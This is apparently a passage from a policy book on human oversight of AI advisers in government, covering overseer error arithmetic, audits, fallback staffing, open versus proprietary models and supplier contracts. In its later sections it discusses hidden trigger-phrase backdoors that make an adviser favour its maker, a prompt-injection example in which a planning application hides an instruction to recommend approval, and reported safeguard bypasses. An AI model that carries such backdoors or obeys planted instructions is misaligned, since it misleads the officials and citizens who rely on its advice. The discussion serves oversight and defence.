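Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% normally but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced this effect but didn't remove it. An accurate AI can also weaken the human check on its advice. In an earlier experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters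 whose AI the researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Combining them improved the result when people were better than the AI at a task (g = 0.46) and made it worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The losses were mainly in making decisions, while combinations did well at creating content. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues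 looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Those AI systems are now old, but newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same line of research, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The results varied enormously across settings, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

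This may be partly because a single AI adviser can talk people out of correct answers, as Rahman and colleagues found, and checking an AI's answers online can make people more confident in wrong ones, as Recchia and colleagues found.

If these averages hold, a ministry that wants the fewest mistakes in routine decisions should leave them to whichever is more accurate, the human or the AI, and as AI improves, that will more often be the AI. But the experiments measure average accuracy on questions with known answers, mostly with an AI that makes unintentional errors. They provide little evidence about captured or deceptive advice, or about errors too rare to appear in an experiment.

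### An overseer who makes things worse

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A human overseer reverses 100 of the 1,000. Of these, 15 were wrong and needed reversing, and 85 were right. The number of errors rises from 20 to

20 − 15 + 85 = 90.

This reasonably careful overseer caught three-quarters of the AI's errors and left 91% of its correct decisions alone. But the AI made 980 correct decisions, so even a small rate of needless reversals produces many new errors. To avoid adding more errors than they corrected, the overseer would have to reverse no more than 15 of those 980.

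The same person would be useful if the AI were less accurate.

| AI's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the overseer corrects | Errors the overseer adds | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 85 | 90 |
| 100 | 75 | 78 | 103 |
| 200 | 150 | 69 | 119 |

At these rates, the overseer reduces the total only if the AI is wrong more than about 10% of the time. An agency that introduced human review when its system was poor should therefore retest the arrangement after each upgrade.

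Some official guidance makes the problem worse. Green found several documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the law should treat its decisions as fully automated. To avoid this, an office could tell its staff to reverse 5% of decisions. If the algorithm made 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and staff reversed 50 decisions at random, they would on average correct one error and add 49, raising the total to 68.

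### When a veto is still worth having

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the example, the overseer prevents 15 errors and causes 85, so the oversight is worth having if an error it prevents does at least six times as much harm as one it causes. A nuclear launch on a false alarm far exceeds that threshold, while a wrongly approved parking permit does not meet it.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends 10,000 adjustments a year at a water treatment plant, and one of them would poison a city. A human operator can veto any adjustment. The operator needlessly blocks 9% of the safe ones, which causes short delays, and has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the dangerous one. Over ten years, the vetoes would cause about 9,000 delays and prevent one poisoning on average. Most people would accept that, even though nearly all the vetoes would be mistaken.

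This works because blocking an adjustment is safe. But if an AI adviser recommends evacuating a valley below a failing dam, a veto could kill everyone who stays. The person in charge should be able to order an evacuation without the AI's agreement, but should need a second person's approval to cancel one that the AI recommends. Someone has to choose a safe default for each reserved decision before an emergency.

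The argument for reserving decisions for humans can be taken too far, since anyone can imagine a disaster that follows from an ordinary decision. Before reserving a decision, an institution should describe a plausible way it could cause irreversible harm and show in tests that a human would have a real chance of noticing the danger. The list of reserved decisions should also be short. An operator looking for one dangerous recommendation among 10,000 will struggle to stay alert, but can give far more attention to the 50 that affect the chlorine supply.

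A veto also has value that average accuracy does not measure, because it gives a human with separate information a chance to stop a captured or deceptive adviser on the few questions where it misleads. Whether to order a strike that will kill people is also a question of values, which someone accountable to the public should decide. This justifies keeping a human in charge only if the human can really refuse, because otherwise they are only there to take the blame.

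### Making the human decision count

An official can write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice, so that the agency can later compare the two. Doing this for every case would use up most of the time the AI saves. Doing it for a random sample of one case in 20 would take much less time and still show whether staff can decide cases unaided. For the few irreversible decisions, the official should write down a provisional decision every time.

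It also helps to have a second reviewer check each reversal. Suppose the 100 reversals in the earlier example go to another reviewer who is as accurate as the first, judges the files without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided, and makes independent mistakes. The second reviewer would confirm about 11 of the 15 justified reversals and about 7 of the 85 unjustified ones. If the agency acted only on the reversals that both reviewers supported, it would end up with about 16 errors, compared with 20 for the AI alone and 90 if it acted on every reversal. The benefit depends on the reviewers' independence. If the second reviewer confirmed more than about 13% of the unjustified reversals, perhaps because both had the same training, the agency would again do worse than the AI alone.

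Auditors can check how often staff approve the AI's recommendations, but a high rate may only mean that the advice is good. To tell the difference, they can add invented cases with recommendations they know to be wrong. If a staff member approves 45 out of 50, the human check is mostly a formality. The auditors should also include invented cases with correct recommendations, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. They have to remove every invented case before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

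Perez proposes a delay between an AI system's instruction and its irreversible effect, so that an authorised person has time to notice a mistake and intervene. For example, a bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a registry might keep deleted files recoverable for a week. Perez would limit this to actions harmful enough to justify waiting, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. The delay is useful only if somebody is assigned to check for mistakes during it.

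Niu would combine delays with forced checks, in which the software does not accept an approval until the official asks for more evidence, inspects the sources or writes down a reason. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will adopt them voluntarily, and suggests that governments require them when they buy software. Writing a reason can also become a formality, particularly if the official asks the AI to write it.

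One of Niu's three other proposals is a record of what the AI left out. Alongside each important recommendation, the system would list the documents it used, those it found but excluded, and those it cut short, with a standard reason for each. Reviewers could then see, for instance, whether an AI legal adviser regularly drops rulings that favour tenants. The record would not reveal documents the system could never have found, so if a government allows its adviser only approved sources, someone must also review the approved list.

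Niu also wants an independent safety office that can stop an agency from releasing a system and that records the releases it has delayed or blocked. Finally, Niu would require a critique of each important recommendation and a written decision between the two. This resembles using a devil's advocate or a debate between AI systems, and would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

These proposals are plausible, but Niu has not tested them. His data, which cover ten countries from 2016 to 2024, suggest that as a country's public services became more digital, it was less likely to have an AI failure recorded in a public database. Niu thinks capable administrations may absorb failures before the public notices, but he accepts that they may just have fewer. The data cannot settle the matter, because there are only 80 observations and the result is barely statistically significant in one analysis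 and not significant in another.

None of these measures protects an official whose career suffers after rejecting an AI's advice. An agency could promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong, and ask those who approved bad advice for the same explanation it asks of those who override. That would at least remove the advantage of always agreeing with the AI.

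### Working without the AI

A minister cannot really refuse an AI adviser's help if the ministry no longer functions without it. The ministry may also lose the adviser without choosing to. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the headline of a news report Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

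The withdrawal probably did little damage, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few institutions could have come to depend on it. If the same order had come a year after release, it could have stopped work in many countries for almost three weeks.

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running when AI fails or someone has to stop it. They would only have to provide a defined minimum, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules. Perez found no existing law that imposes this duty. American rules require hospitals, power companies and banks to plan for emergencies and recovery, but don't require them to be able to deliver their services without AI. The EU's AI Act allows backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require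 them.

Perez also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records and to practise restoring them. He does not otherwise say what staff or drills the duty would require, but a calculation for one hospital gives some idea.

Suppose an emergency department receives 240 patients a day. With an AI system, a nurse needs two minutes to assess how urgent each case is, so the work takes 8 nurse-hours. A full assessment by hand takes eight minutes per patient, or 32 nurse-hours. If the law requires only that nurses sort patients into three groups, which takes four minutes per patient, the hospital needs 16 nurse-hours. On the first day without AI, it must find 8 more nurse-hours than its rota provides, from nurses who still know how to sort patients without it.

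To keep 40 nurses in practice, the hospital could have each of them do one eight-hour shift of full assessments by hand every three months. A nurse sees 60 patients in that shift, which would take two hours with the AI, so each shift adds six hours of work. The total is 960 hours a year, a little more than half of one full-time job. That is a modest amount of time for a large hospital. The best argument for making the shifts a legal duty is that the extra hours recur every year, and a manager who cuts them will look efficient until the AI fails.

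Practice shifts can also be fairly safe. The AI can keep running where the nurse cannot see it, while a supervisor compares the two assessments and steps in if they differ seriously. The hospital would then learn how accurate its staff are without help and have a regular independent check on the AI.

But such shifts do not test whether the hospital can work with the AI switched off. Its appointment system or laboratory software may depend on the same model without anyone realising. Only a real shutdown would reveal this. The hospital could start with one department on a quiet day and later hold drills without warning. Some drills should last for days, since staff can cover an afternoon with overtime but not the 19 days between the American order and Fable 5's worldwide return.

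Neighbouring hospitals need to practise working without AI together. Each may plan to borrow nurses from the others, which works if one hospital's computers break down but not if a common-cause failure takes the same AI away from all of them at once. A regional authority can find out how many hospitals are counting on the same nurses, but only a joint drill will show how the hospitals cope.

A ministry's essential work might be estimating the cost of an emergency measure or briefing the cabinet on a flood. To stay in practice, officials could prepare one in every 20 briefings without AI. New recruits could prepare a larger share, because they still have to learn the skill. The ministry should also decide in advance which work can wait if AI is unavailable, since working by hand can take much longer. Engineers at the Kazakh sovereign wealth fund, for instance, could make only one waterflooding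 decision by hand in the time they now need to make 20 with AI.

Perez argues that a regulator with the power to shut down AI systems must be able to act without them. It also needs to know that the hospitals and banks it supervises can cope with a shutdown. A regulator that expects patients to die if it shuts down a suspect system will hesitate, perhaps until the system has done more harm than the shutdown would have.

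Falling back on human staff is a slow and expensive way to handle the loss of a single AI supplier. A second AI system can take over more of the work, especially if the institution can run it on its own machines, where no foreign government or company can switch it off. Trained staff are still necessary when both systems fail together, or when the institution no longer trusts the advice and has reason to think the second system would give the same advice.

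## Open models as a check on proprietary ones

A ministry that loses its AI adviser can switch to a second system, but only if the company or government that cut off the first cannot cut off the second too. This is hard to guarantee with a proprietary model because its developer keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), and customers send their questions to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls.

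Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code secret. The developer of a fully open model publishes those too. Companies and journalists often call both kinds "open source", but outsiders can check how a developer made a model only if it is fully open.

| Kind of model | Weights | Training data and code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Secret | Secret | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
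| Open-weight | Published | Usually secret, at least in part | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Fully open | Published | Published | Switzerland's Apertus |

### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, anyone can get the model's design, weights, training data and training recipes. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, also titled *Apertus*, adds that the team published its source code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The licence allows commercial use.

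Public funds paid for the project. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that training took more than 10 million hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and used 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from over 1,000 languages. About 40% of the data is not in English. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the computing would have cost about $20 million. Salaries, failed experiments and later versions would add to that, but a rich country could afford the total alone, and several smaller ones could share it.

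The team released an improved version in July 2026. According to EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, the new version can also process images and audio, and is better at reasoning and following instructions, but the announcement gives no test scores. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", so it is probably well behind the best of those models.

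Apertus's users have chosen tasks that do not need the best model. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without having to send them to a company. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it in its newsroom to prepare local political news. Its journalists also built a tool on Apertus that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who said one thing and later did another. These uses show that a public model can be useful to institutions, but not that it can advise a cabinet well.

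### What a ministry can do with a downloaded model

Suppose a housing office refuses a family housing on the advice of an open-weight model, and the appeal reaches a tribunal two years later. The tribunal can rerun the case, which might be impossible with a proprietary model because the supplier might have retired that version by then. The tribunal needs the same weights, instructions, documents and settings, so the office has to save them or record exactly which ones it used. If the office published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at the time, the tribunal can confirm that it has the same ones.

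A language model's output usually involves some randomness, so the tribunal should run the case many times. If the model recommends refusal in 55 of 100 runs, the original recommendation was largely a matter of chance, and the family has a strong argument for a fresh decision. The tribunal can also change one fact and rerun the case itself, without relying on the office. The dossier that Caputo proposes for each agency's AI system would record which version the agency had used, but outsiders can rerun that version only if they can get it.

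If the office took its advice from a proprietary model, an open model can provide a second opinion but cannot show why the proprietary model recommended refusal. A ministry can get this second opinion even on secret papers if it runs the open model on its own machines.

A university's model like Apertus is particularly useful for questions on which all AI companies have a similar interest, such as whether to regulate them. Comparing the companies' models with Apertus might expose a bias they share, because its builders have less to lose from regulation. The comparison is imperfect because Apertus may have been trained on some of the same web pages.

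Researchers can also study what happens inside an open model. They might record its internal activity while it compares two bids for a contract, and look for a pattern that appears whenever one bid comes from the model's maker. If they suppress the pattern and the recommendation changes, the maker's name probably influenced the choice, whatever reasons the model gave. If they find no such pattern, they may have missed it. The developer of a proprietary model can run the same experiment, but outsiders need the developer's permission.

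A ministry can keep using an open model after its developer withdraws it or changes the terms for newer versions. This protects the ministry only if it already has a copy of the model, machines that can run it and staff who know how. If the ministry runs the model on a foreign company's cloud servers, it still depends on that company. The ministry also has to find and fix new security problems without the developer's help.

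### What the weights do not reveal

Nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents it learned from. If an open-weight model gives a wrong figure for rural unemployment, officials cannot easily tell whether it learned the figure from an outdated report or made it up. With a fully open model, someone can search the training data for the figure and find out which source to correct.

Access to a model's weights also does not let researchers rule out hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer trains an adviser to favour the developer's own products only when a request contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Researchers can narrow the search by examining the model's internal activity, but they have no method that is certain to find the phrase.

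A secret phrase is useful to the developer only if it appears in the ministry's requests, so someone who wanted to influence policy would do better with an ordinary trigger, such as the name of a product or a disputed territory. Testers can guess many of these and check them by changing the name in a request and asking again.

Publishing training data makes hidden behaviour harder to plant, because auditors can look for documents that would teach it. They would need software, since a person reading 300 words a minute would take about 70,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. They would also have to trust that the published data is complete, though the checkpoints allow a partial test of this. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next 1% of the training with the published data, and compare the result with the team's next checkpoint. For Apertus, this would take about 100,000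 GPU hours, compared with 10 million for the full training run. Slight differences between computers prevent an exact match, so the test is more likely to detect a different dataset than a few planted documents.

### How far behind the best open models are

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. CAISI had estimated a lag of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

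The size of the gap depends on the task. The table shows some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and for the best of three American proprietary models (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
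| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 did worst, relative to its rivals, on PortBench, the only one of these tests that CAISI keeps private. Models may have learned the answers to public tests in training, so their scores on those tests can make them look better than they are. PortBench tasks are also longer and of a different kind, which may explain much of the gap. But a ministry's questions are also new to the model, so the ministry should not assume from close exam scores that an open model is nearly as good as a proprietary one.

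Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the hacking ability of Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 with that of earlier proprietary models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the most recent leading models.

None of these tests measures policy advice. If the gap is similar for policy advice, a ministry with a good open model gets advice about as good as the best it could have bought half a year earlier. That will often be enough for a question about pensions, but it may not be for a trade negotiation if the other side has a newer model.

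### American companies and Chinese models

Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a country that uses them to check American companies may end up depending on China. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites estimates that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on relations with China, attributes the growth to most Chinese developers publishing their weights and charging little. More people therefore use and adapt the models, which improves them and attracts still more users.

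On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on this trend. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen fear Chinese AI will be even harder to remove, since a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products.

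IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures from the report, which examined three companies. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

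Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to develop open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank supported the report and told Smalley that companies always neglect security to save money up front, and that China knows this. None of the three companies immediately responded to her request for comment.

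In their evidence to the committees, the companies partly answered the report. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, which was part of a larger system, would take six months.

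The comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairmen suggest, because China cannot switch off a model already on an American server. It can still stop supplying better versions, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Chinese developers stopped publishing today, users would have time to switch, but the models they had would fall further behind every month.

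The chairmen's concern about origins is better founded. Suppose a ministry buys its main adviser from one American company and its backup from another, and both companies have adapted Qwen. The ministry thinks it has redundancy but is consulting two versions of the same model, which may share the same faults. According to Luong, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. A bill of materials would help the ministry avoid this mistake even if it had no worries about China.

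A complete ban on Chinese models in government would remove a useful check. A Chinese model is unlikely to share an American company's commercial interests, so it might expose advice that favours that company. A ministry could run one on a machine with no internet connection and use it only for comparison. The Chinese military appears to see value in a similar arrangement, since the committees found a procurement record that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

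### Tests for political slant and security

In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This is good evidence of a slant, which matters more for a foreign ministry than for a travel agency. Running the models on a domestic server does not remove the slant.

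But the test looked only for Chinese narratives, so it cannot show that American models are neutral. An American model might be just as unreliable about American foreign policy. The tester also had an interest in the result. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying the evaluation shows that "American AI dominates". A country that belongs to neither side should write its own test questions, including some that could embarrass each government.

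The DeepSeek models were also less secure. Agents based on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. This weakness could affect advice as well as computer systems. For instance, a construction company could hide a sentence in its planning application instructing any AI that reads it to recommend approval.

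The newer GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried got it to follow such instructions, although it resisted attacks that CAISI developed itself less well than American proprietary models did. Being Chinese or open-weight therefore does not by itself make a model easy to hijack, so a ministry should test each version separately. The assessment did not cover political slant, so it does not show whether that has also changed.

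CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so these tests did not require the permission that outside examiners need to look inside an American company. It repeated two of the developer's tests to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Anyone with enough computing power could check CAISI's work in the same way, so an examiner from another country could find out whether American testers had treated a Chinese model fairly.

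### When an open model learns from a proprietary one

An open model is a poor check on a proprietary one if it was trained on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Distillation is cheap and often legitimate, as when EPFL used it to make compact versions of Apertus. But the House Homeland Security Committee reports that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models and copy their abilities. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic made similar allegations about its Claude models in October 2026 and introduced new defences.

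If the allegations are true, the copies may have inherited mistakes as well as abilities. Suppose a proprietary adviser gets 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. An open model that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes would repeat about 6 of those wrong answers and disagree with the other 74. If it had learned 40 of the 80 wrong answers from the proprietary model and made independent mistakes on the rest, it would disagree with only about 37. A ministry that did not know about the distillation would expect the open model to expose about twice as many mistakes as it does.

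It is uncertain how much this happens in practice. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers, but shared web pages and hard questions can also cause that. Shared mistakes are better evidence when they are peculiar. If a proprietary adviser invents a court case, including the parties' names, and an open model cites the same case, coincidence is very unlikely. Both may have picked up the error from the same source, or one may have learned it from the other. A ministry could collect such mistakes from its main adviser and count how many a candidate backup repeats. If the backup is fully open, the ministry could also search its training data for text that another AI wrote.

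### Contracts that make it possible to leave

A ministry that prefers a proprietary adviser can reduce its dependence through its contract with the supplier. If replacing a model takes six months, as DoorDash estimated, and the supplier can withdraw it with 30 days' notice, the customer could be without a replacement for about five months. The ministry should measure how long a replacement would take, ideally by doing a trial replacement, and require at least that much notice.

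The contract should also speed up the replacement. The ministry needs to own its instructions, test questions and records of past advice, and be able to export them in a format other systems can read. If it has paid the supplier to adapt the model to its work, it should keep the data used, because the adapted weights will probably stay with the supplier. Software that can send the same request to several models also helps, although each model may need different instructions to work well.

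Audit rights help with problems that switching suppliers would fix too late. The ministry could require notice before each new version, permission to test the model without revealing which questions are tests, and access to old versions for as long as people can appeal decisions based on them. Large governments can probably get such terms. A small country or a single hospital may have to accept the standard contract unless it negotiates jointly with others.

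A contract cannot override a government order. When the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign users from two models in June 2026, a longer notice period would not have helped those users. A supplier could deposit a copy of the weights with a trustee in the customer's country, who would release it if the service stopped. But few developers would agree, because the weights are among their most valuable property and an extra copy would make theft more likely. Their government might also forbid it. For a country that fears sanctions, an open model is the more realistic protection.

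### Public models and what they cost

Governments can fund open models in several ways. Switzerland trained one from scratch. A cheaper choice is to run an existing open-weight model for all public bodies, much as the Swiss supercomputing centre offers Apertus 1.5 to the country's academics. The United States may support its own industry instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (September 2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

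American open-weight models already exist, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the House chairmen found none that matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. Closing that gap would make the United States less dependent on China. It would make auditing easier only if the developers also published their training data, which a programme aimed at winning market share might not require. An American open-weight model would leave Kenya or Brazil as uncertain about its contents as a Chinese one would.

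Public ownership does not prevent capture either. A government that funds a model can fill the training data with official statistics and leave out its critics' writing. If it publishes the data, opposition parties and journalists can at least look for what is missing. It should also leave the choice of data to a body that ministers cannot easily dismiss.

A public model continues to cost money after it is trained. At the same assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, running a machine with eight GPUs continuously costs about $140,000 a year, excluding staff. A ministry could instead rent one for a few hours a week, but might find none available in an emergency, when it needs the backup. Several countries could share one public model and save most of the expense of training. They would also share its mistakes, so each should have another adviser for its most important decisions.

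A ministry that makes the open model its main adviser gives up some accuracy every day to protect itself against the rare withdrawal of a proprietary model. It can avoid most of this loss by using the proprietary model for ordinary work and the open one for comparison. It should still use the open model alone now and then, so that staff learn which tasks it does badly.

The most serious harm may be to people outside the ministry. Criminals can download an open model too, and nobody can recall it. GLM-5.3 can carry out sophisticated hacking tasks without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with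 GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI agrees that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Attackers are already using open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. A bank that cannot access a restricted American model can use an open one to look for its own weaknesses, but it has to find and fix them before an attacker finds them.

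This risk is a reason for governments to be careful about which models they publish, not to avoid open models altogether. Checking pension advice does not require a model that can hack a bank, and a modest public model like Apertus adds little to what criminals can already download. The decision is harder for a model near the frontier, because skill at writing software is useful for both legitimate work and hacking. A government could give the weights of such a model only to courts, auditors and selected universities, which could then rerun decisions and study the model's internals. But a small charity challenging a benefit decision would have to persuade one of these institutions to take up its case, and a foreign ministry that relied on the model could lose access like any other customer.
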